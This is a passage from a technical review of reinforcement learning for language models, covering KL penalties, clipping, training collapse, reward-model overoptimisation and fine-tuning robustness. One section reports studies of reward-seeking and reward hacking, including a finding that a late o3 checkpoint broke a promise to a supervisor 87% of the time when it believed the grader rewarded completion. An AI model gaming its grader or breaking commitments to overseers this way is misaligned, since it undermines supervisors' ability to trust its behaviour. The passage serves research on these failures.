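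Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers up to 12 steps old. They found instead that a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001 lowered the best accuracy and did not prevent collapse. However, their beta was a fifth as large, and they deliberately chose hardware on which the programs for writing answers and for training compute different values for the model's probabilities. Earlier work had found that this mismatch can make training collapse even when the answers are fresh. The failure of a small penalty under these severe conditions is compatible with a larger one succeeding under milder conditions.

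*Stable Asynchrony* traces the collapse to a few answers that dominate the update. To correct for staleness, training weights each answer by its current probability divided by its probability when the old model wrote it. Small changes multiply across tokens. If every token in a 500-token answer has become 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The effective sample size measures how many answers really contribute:

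effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 64 answers have equal weights, the effective sample size is 64. If one answer has a weight of 50 and the other 63 each have a weight of 1, it falls to 113² / 2,563, or about 5, and the update is nearly as noisy as one based on five answers.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore scaled the learning rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch. In the example, this would reduce the learning rate to about 28% of its normal value. They also reduced noise further by adjusting the baseline for comparing rewards. With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B trained stably on answers 10 steps old. It reached 71.6% on MATH problems, compared with 72.0% for training on fresh answers, and used 31% less computing time. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also improved stability, but the model learned more slowly and ended with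 lower accuracy.

An adaptive limit therefore kept the speed gain without the drawback of a permanently tight limit. This weakens the case for a general trade-off between stability and performance, at least over a few hundred steps.

### Removing and tightening the clip

GRPO uses the probability ratio ρ both to weight each update and to decide when to clip it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed each use separately while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, with two updates per batch. Training became unstable when they removed the clip, but removing the weight made little difference.

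A related method, which used neither the ratio nor clipping, collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in both runs. Adding a strong enough KL penalty stabilised it, so one constraint could make up for the loss of another.

Even when clipping is in the code, it has no effect if training makes only one update per batch, because the model being updated is the one that wrote the answers and every ratio is exactly 1. Under these conditions, GRPO improved at first, then collapsed during an 800-step run. In a longer run with a KL penalty of 0.001, the reward fell to zero around step 900, so the small penalty may only have delayed the collapse. Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested no larger penalty in this setting.

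Some methods can work without clipping for a while. After 300 steps, Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, had a reward of 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it. Leaving out the division often makes updates smaller. If one of eight answers is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 under Dr. GRPO. Clipping has less effect when updates are smaller, but 300 steps are too few to rule out a later collapse.

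None of these experiments found a gain from simply removing the clip. A gain did appear when another constraint took its place. Zhang, Kim and colleagues designed a rule, which they call gating, that skips any answer whose tokens have an average probability above about 86%. In 800-step runs with 16 updates per batch, the results were:

| Limit on updates | Best reward | Final reward | Final entropy |
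|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 0.68 | 0.66 | 2.21 |
| Gating only | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.64 |

Removing clipping from the combined method raised the final reward from 0.70 to 0.76, so clipping can reduce performance when something else keeps training stable.

Melo and colleagues studied how much faster a model learns when each update can be larger and noisier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with five times the usual learning rate and one-twelfth the usual batch size. With every method they tested, the model needed fewer answers to make real improvements on checkable problems. But as training continued with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm, accuracy collapsed to below its level before training.

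Clipping with the standard ε of 0.2 did not prevent the collapse when Melo and colleagues reused each batch two or five times. Tighter clipping made training steadier but reduced accuracy, more so with five uses than with two. Of the KL penalties they tested, only the strongest, with a β of 1, helped prevent catastrophic updates, and it also lowered performance.

Their own method avoided much of this drawback by estimating how strongly each token would change the model's behaviour and dropping only those with the largest predicted effects. It rejected fewer than 8% of tokens and remained stable at the high learning rate. It needed about one-thirtieth as many answers as ordinary GRPO to reach similar accuracy on MATH, and about one-ninth as many to reach similar average accuracy across eight test sets. The constraint made faster learning possible, contrary to the first premise.

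### Competing explanations for the decline

One proposed cause is that the model comes to give only a few kinds of answer. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by three correct methods, which it uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A trained model that always uses the first has a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.5), or 0.69 nats, from the reference. With a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.001, dropping the other two methods reduces the reward by only 0.0007. If the distributions were swapped, the divergence would be infinite, because the trained model never uses two of the reference model's methods.

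Huang, Wu and colleagues observed a decline that fits this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, began to fall. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, at step 140, and tried several KL penalties with that checkpoint as the reference. Penalty weights (beta) of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. As beta rose, the ordinary KL divergence shrank much faster than the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which suggests that the model was still losing some of its earlier ways of answering.

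To fix this, they added one correct answer from the reference model to every group and adjusted the training objective to match. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0% in 200 more training steps. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they used AIME 2024 to choose which saved model to report. But accuracy also rose from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 and from 38.3% to 42.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

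Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, partly blame the KL penalty for narrowing the range of answers a model gives. The best distribution under the penalty keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to the others. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, training with even a very low penalty weight (beta) gives them probabilities of about 99% and 1%. Lee and colleagues therefore alter the reference distribution to favour neglected answers. They advise against simply removing the penalty because they say doing so can lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

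In this example, though, the rare answer becomes ten times as likely as before, so the ideal optimum does not explain why a correct method would disappear. Limited sampling explains it better. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, so training seldom rewards it. A KL penalty can limit the loss of such answers without reversing it.

A second explanation is nearly the opposite. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, found that collapse came with a sharp rise in entropy, meaning the model's choices became more scattered. They trained Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B with four updates per batch. The collapses began between about steps 160 and 600, depending on the model and dataset.

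To test whether rising entropy contributes to collapse, YSS and colleagues estimated how each token's update would change entropy. When they dropped updates with a large predicted increase, training stayed stable for all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also dropped updates with a large predicted decrease, training collapsed earlier than ordinary training did. On MATH problems, Gemma collapsed at about step 250 instead of about step 500. Training on fewer tokens therefore cannot by itself explain the benefit. Because they deliberately chose settings that led to collapse, the experiments don't show how common this kind of failure is.

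Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose a third cause, single updates that change the model too much. They prove that if training changes an outcome's probability p by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

δ² / [2p(1 − p)]

The same change in probability produces about 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Updates to answers to which the model already assigns high probability can therefore be especially disruptive. A KL penalty limits the average distance from the reference model, but a small penalty may not prevent one such update.

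The gating experiments support this. Training stayed stable when the most probable answers were discarded, but collapsed within 100 steps when the same share was discarded at random. Probable answers that were wrong also had to be discarded. Training on a wrong answer lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those in correct steps that the model was confident about.

These accounts partly conflict. Narrowing usually lowers entropy, but entropy rose in the collapses that YSS and colleagues studied. In ordinary runs, gating kept entropy higher than GRPO did, but with 16 updates per batch, it kept entropy lower than clipping did. The accounts may be compatible if a model first becomes too confident and updates against its confident choices then scatter its probabilities, but none of these experiments establishes that sequence.

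The findings on clipping also conflict. Melo and colleagues found that tighter clipping made training steadier, whereas YSS and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which it did not do so consistently. Clipping limits changes in probability whether they raise or lower entropy, so its effect may depend on which updates it blocks. An engineer cannot assume that tighter clipping (a smaller ε) is safer without testing it on the specific task.

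### Replacing the reference model

Regularly replacing the reference model loosens the constraint without removing the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that this can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

Huang, Wu and colleagues compared keeping the reference fixed with replacing it every 80, 120 or 160 steps. All three replacement schedules reached a higher peak on AIME 2024 than the fixed reference. These runs added correct answers from the reference instead of using a KL penalty, so the benefit came from updating the source of those answers.

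The quality of the reference model matters too. When the method started from a model that had already declined, at step 200, it still improved the model but reached a lower peak than when it started from the best model. Replacing the reference on a fixed schedule could therefore preserve a decline if nobody checks the new reference first. With an ordinary KL penalty, going back to the original base model led to rapid deterioration.

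### Learning from fixed data

Research on simulated robots had already shown that a system can do badly when it learns from recorded data without staying close to it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data. The agent that only learned from the record did much worse than the one that chose the actions that produced it.

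The cause was error in the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. It also uses that estimate to calculate the value of earlier actions, which spreads the error. If the same error recurs at every step and gamma is 0.99, it can accumulate to about 150. An agent that acts in the world can correct the error by trying the action, but an agent with fixed data cannot.

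Fujimoto and colleagues solved much of the problem by allowing only actions similar to those in the data. Removing that constraint raises the agent's estimate of its own performance but lowers its real performance. This clearly shows harm from a missing constraint, but it contradicts the premise that removing constraints improves measured performance, if "measured performance" means results in the actual task.

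Later methods used simpler constraints. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) added a penalty on the squared distance between the agent's action and the recorded one, and matched the results of more complicated algorithms. However, *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020) showed that an explicit constraint is not always necessary. Its agents trained on everything that an earlier agent had experienced while learning to play Atari video games, and some outperformed that agent without any rule that kept them close to its actions. The large and varied record left fewer actions untried, so the new agents had less need of a constraint.

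Language models trained on stale answers are an intermediate case, because new answers keep arriving, though late. Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect their gating rule to weaken as answers become much staler. For much staler answers, they recommend methods that use a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to a reference model or to the model that wrote the answers.

### Collapse and brittleness

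A simple program could detect training collapse. YSS and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its reward falls below half its earlier value within 50 steps and stays there for at least 10 steps.

The decline that Huang, Wu and colleagues studied is harder to notice, because the training reward kept rising while accuracy on new competition problems fell. Engineers could detect it only by testing the model on problems outside the training set. The model had learned patterns that worked on its training problems but did not carry over to others. Flawed scoring was not the cause, since the reward still depended on correct answers.

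That test can also miss brittleness, because a model may do well on new problems from the same competition and still fail when users phrase questions differently or ask about another subject.

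## Optimising an imperfect reward too far

No program can check whether a summary is helpful or a story is good, so engineers usually train the system against the score of a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. This training tests the second premise, that beyond some point a rising score no longer reflects what the designers wanted.

### A gold model in place of people

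Testing this with people would require new human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores, which they did not use in the optimisation.

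They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. The other method was PPO. With both, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

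best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at about 20 nats with a gold score of 1.8, and returns to its starting level at about 148 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

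Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy learned from, such as much longer ones. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise is independent of true quality and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score keeps rising at half the rate of the proxy score. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the damage.

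At any given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but the same gold score. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and their unpenalised runs still had PPO's clipping, which slows movement away from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues raised the gold score with resets that did not change the optimum, which also suggests that the details of training matter.

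*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories. A language model of the same size served as the judge, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge tracked real progress. When the training judge had been trained to reason before judging, the story-writing model's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the later version would win only about 15% of comparisons with the version at the peak.

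Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered at once reached the higher peak. A reward model's accuracy on existing answers therefore poorly predicts how much optimisation it can withstand.

### How much optimisation the data can support

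Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

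The peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, so it is nearly linear in ln M. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

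Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training one against the proxies, so the result describes the ideal outcome of a KL penalty more directly than it describes a long run of reinforcement learning.

The formula comes from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction p of all answers is suitable. The base model picks a suitable answer independently of the rewards, so its average true reward is μ. The trained model also learns from M comparisons, chosen independently of the rewards, and can diverge from the base model by at most K nats. Its gain is its average true reward minus μ.

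Two separate limits apply to this gain. One comes from K. The earlier derivation of the best distribution under a KL penalty showed that the average reward minus beta × KL can never exceed beta × ln Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/beta). Writing 1/t for beta and measuring rewards from μ gives

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) × ln[average of exp(t × (R − μ)) under the base model]

This inequality applies to the whole random process of rewards, comparisons, prompt and chosen answer. Training alters only the choice, so the divergence for the whole process is still at most K. For a normally distributed reward, the average in the brackets is exp(t²σ²/2), so

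gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). Adding them gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z*, the largest value of R − μ among suitable answers that appear in the data, or zero if none is positive. On average there are at most 2pM such answers. The largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, so

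average of exp(t × Z*) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential function curves upwards, so t times the average of Z* is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Hence

gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits must hold, so

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

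Take σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. Then 2pM is 6,000, and ln(6,001) is about 8.7. At 1 nat the gain can be at most 1.4, and at 4 nats at most 2.8. Beyond about 8.7 nats the bound stops rising, at about 4.2. With the same σ and p, other amounts of data give:

| Comparisons | KL divergence at which the bound stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6 |
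| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7 |

More data can therefore justify a looser constraint, but only slightly. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats of useful movement. A team that loosens its constraint in proportion to its data will soon optimise far beyond what the data can support.

The 8.7 nats are an upper limit rather than a recommended setting. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of roughly σ√(2 × min[K, ln(p√(2M))]) when data are plentiful. In the example, this formula gives a gain of only about 2.0, reached at about 2 nats. Their model treats every answer's reward as independent, whereas a real reward model learns about one answer from similar ones. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset. A limit in nats also doesn't carry over between methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement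 learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

The bound levels off but never falls. To show what is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward then equals average true reward for any policy, so removing the KL limit does no harm on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from faults in the proxy, which training can exploit when the constraint is loose.

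### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL limit protects against these faults only if exploiting them requires a large change in the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a small change can be enough when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than exponentially as t grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference model. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their frequency to 1% adds about 15 to the average proxy reward but moves the model only 0.15 nats from the reference. Raising the frequency of errors above 100,000 to 0.01% adds the same amount and moves the model only 0.002 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality above would limit the gains at these two distances to 0.55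 and 0.07. In the heavy-tailed case, the average proxy reward can rise without limit while almost all the model's answers, and so its average usefulness, stay the same.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails, but they found no sign that current reward models have them.

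Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality, with no peak. This refutes the second premise for such a proxy. They suspect that quality fell in the gold-model experiments because error and quality were not independent. For example, suppose a proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, yet nearly every answer with an extremely high score will be a mediocre one that the proxy overrated.

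### Limiting where a system ends up

A KL penalty on a model's choices has another weakness when the system acts over many steps. A change of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, and can lead the system into situations it has never encountered. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the original at each step made almost the same individual choices, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

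Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy encounters over time. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average, under the new policy, of (new probability / old probability) − 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it is much less sensitive to extreme changes. If the new policy spends 1% of its time in a state that it visits a million times as often as the old policy did, that state adds 0.14 nats to the KL divergence but about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tailed example with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

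They compared these limits in five settings. The table gives the true reward for each, where higher is better:

| Setting | Original policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
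| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, training made every system perform worse than it did with no training, which strongly supports the second premise. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the motorway entrances, so traffic already on the motorway sped up while everyone else waited indefinitely.

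The type of limit mattered most for the insulin pump. The KL limit on actions left it no better than the original policy, while the chi-squared limit achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought (−43.4). For a chat model that writes a single reply, measuring change by actions is the same as measuring it by states visited, so the limits differed only in the divergence used, and the benefit was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. They chose the best strength for each limit using the true reward, which a designer would not have, so the table shows how each limit performs when well tuned.

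Their theory gives a designer some help with tuning. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the original policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of its own reward, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

If r is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have dropped. With a better proxy, the limit on divergence can safely be looser.

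### Distance and direction

Every limit discussed so far restricts how far a system moves but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work on direction instead. In GRPO-style training, if the reward model gets the sign of an answer's advantage wrong, the update reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the final layer of the reward model would have to change to flip each sign:

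margin = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average

The features are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score. If two answers both have an advantage of 0.2 but their features lie 1 and 4 units from the average, their margins are 0.2 and 0.05. Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/margin, so with ε at 0.05, the first answer keeps 75% of its advantage and the second keeps none. In tests on summarisation and general instructions, this method had the highest win rate under a gold model in most settings.

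The method allows for uncertainty only in the reward model's last layer, so it can miss a fault in earlier layers, such as features that don't distinguish a sound argument from a convincing one. Even a checkable reward can miss bad reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program that checks only the final answer gives a faulty argument full marks if its conclusion happens to be right.

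### Strategies that work everywhere

The usual way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut is to train it on more varied data. In Zhao's toy model, a classifier that relies on the shortcut feature would soon fail if its training data included cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. But working out what the grader rewards and supplying it earns high reward in almost any training environment. Researchers call this strategy reward-seeking.

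*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. The boat that circled for checkpoint rewards was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides against faking its test results only because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves exactly as its designers intended.

Good behaviour can have either motive, so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking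 an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on questions of coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate check, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

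More training therefore made the model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Ordinary robustness tests could easily miss this, because a reward-seeking model will do well on new tasks as long as it correctly guesses what the test rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a similar problem in four test environments, where hidden shortcuts sometimes became more common while the normal performance score held steady or improved.

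Varied training may even favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model starts by using each of several tricks in 1% of its attempts, and each trick raises the success rate from 50% to 60% wherever it works. If training keeps only the successful attempts, each round multiplies the odds of using a working trick by 1.2. After 25 rounds in a single environment, the model uses any trick that works there in about 49% of its attempts. If each of the 25 rounds uses a different environment, a trick that works in only one of them reaches about 1.2%, while a strategy that works in all of them, as reward-seeking might, still reaches 49%.

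The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more general mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They verified it in experiments with different models and reinforcement-learning set-ups.

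In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It differs in many ways from the model Højmark and colleagues used, so the reason for the different result is unclear.

A KL penalty is not an obvious remedy either. If a model that already reasons about its grader in 1% of its answers starts doing so in all of them, and nothing else about those answers changes, its KL divergence from the starting model is only ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. With a beta of 0.001, the penalty lowers the reward by less than 0.005. A much stronger penalty might prevent the change, but it would equally discourage a useful habit that started out just as rare.

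## Fine-tuning and the loss of robustness gained in pretraining

A system can lose robustness even when its score has no flaw to exploit. When engineers fine-tune an image classifier on correctly labelled photographs, the score measures what they want, at least for photographs of that kind. But a classifier pretrained on a much broader collection may become worse at recognising sketches or objects in odd positions. Fine-tuning provides the most direct test of the third premise, because researchers can compare the same model at every stage of the process.

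### Robustness that peaks in mid-training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned networks of several sizes on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. After every pass through the fine-tuning data, they measured effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts. The largest pretraining set held 300 million images.

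The pretrained networks rose above the baseline during fine-tuning, then fell back towards it. By the end, their effective robustness had vanished on ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set. Some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Networks trained from scratch never had much effective robustness. At its peak, the best network correctly labelled 237 of the images that every ordinary model got wrong, or about 10% of them.

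Losing effective robustness did not mean getting worse. Accuracy was still rising on both the ordinary and the shifted images. For ImageNet-V2, the baseline was

logit(out) = 0.9225 × logit(in) − 0.4896

Suppose a network scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, then finishes at 85% and 75.2%. Given its ImageNet scores, the baseline predicts 57.2% on ImageNet-V2 at the halfway point and 75.2% at the end. Effective robustness therefore falls from 2.8 points to zero, even though accuracy on the shifted images rises by 15.2 points. Stopping halfway to preserve effective robustness would forgo that gain.

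The experiments also give some reason to doubt that a missing constraint was the cause. The rise and fall looked much the same at different learning rates and when Andreassen and colleagues trained only the last layer. Replay, which mixes in old data, did not help either. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, fell from 69% to 39%. Replay kept it at 63%, but the network's effective robustness was no higher than without replay, so remembering old data and coping with new conditions are evidently different abilities.

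### Distorted features

A pretrained network usually needs a new last layer, because the new task has different labels. Engineers can train that layer alone, which is called linear probing, or train the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods across ten distribution shifts. Training the whole network raised average in-distribution accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 66% to 59%. Linear probing freezes every layer but the last, which is a very tight stability constraint, so this result supports the first and third premises.

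Their explanation is that the new last layer starts with random weights. While it is still wrong, its errors also change the layers below, but only for the kinds of input in the fine-tuning data. A network with two inputs can show this. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already found the feature x₁ + x₂. The last layer only has to multiply this feature by v = 2. But in the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

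Linear probing finds v = 2 and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature's first weight, b₁, which starts at 1. Gradient descent changes v in proportion to b₁, and b₁ in proportion to v, so with very small steps the difference v² − b₁² stays constant. If v starts at 0, that difference is −1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, which gives

v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60

The weight on x₂ inside the feature never changes, because the data contain no information about it, so the finished network computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It makes no error on the training distribution, but its output is 37.5% too low on an input where only x₂ is active. Stopping early would be worse, since v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25.

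If v had started at 2, nothing would have needed to change. The remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network. Across the ten shifts, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution, so the apparent trade-off between the two disappeared. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Every weight was free to move in the second stage, so the gain came from a better starting point.

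The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features, or with a shift as small as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ordinary fine-tuning did better out of distribution than linear probing.

The remedy of training the last layer first has also failed outside classification. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted TransFuser, a driving model, to real camera frames. After 1,000 frames, the model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as it had before, and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. Training the last layer first increased these reactions further, by factors of 1.96 and 1.60. Stronger reactions aren't necessarily driving errors, and at the smallest amount of data, overall tracking error had fallen by 13%, although it had risen by 15% on turns.

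### Averaging the weights

A second remedy lets fine-tuning run its course and then partly reverses it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took CLIP, which can classify images from the names of the classes alone, and averaged its weights before and after fine-tuning:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The table gives results for α = 0.5. The five shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches. The last column uses the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

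| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | +5.8 points |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% | +0.3 points |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | −0.1 points |
| Original and fully fine-tuned weights averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | +1.8 points |

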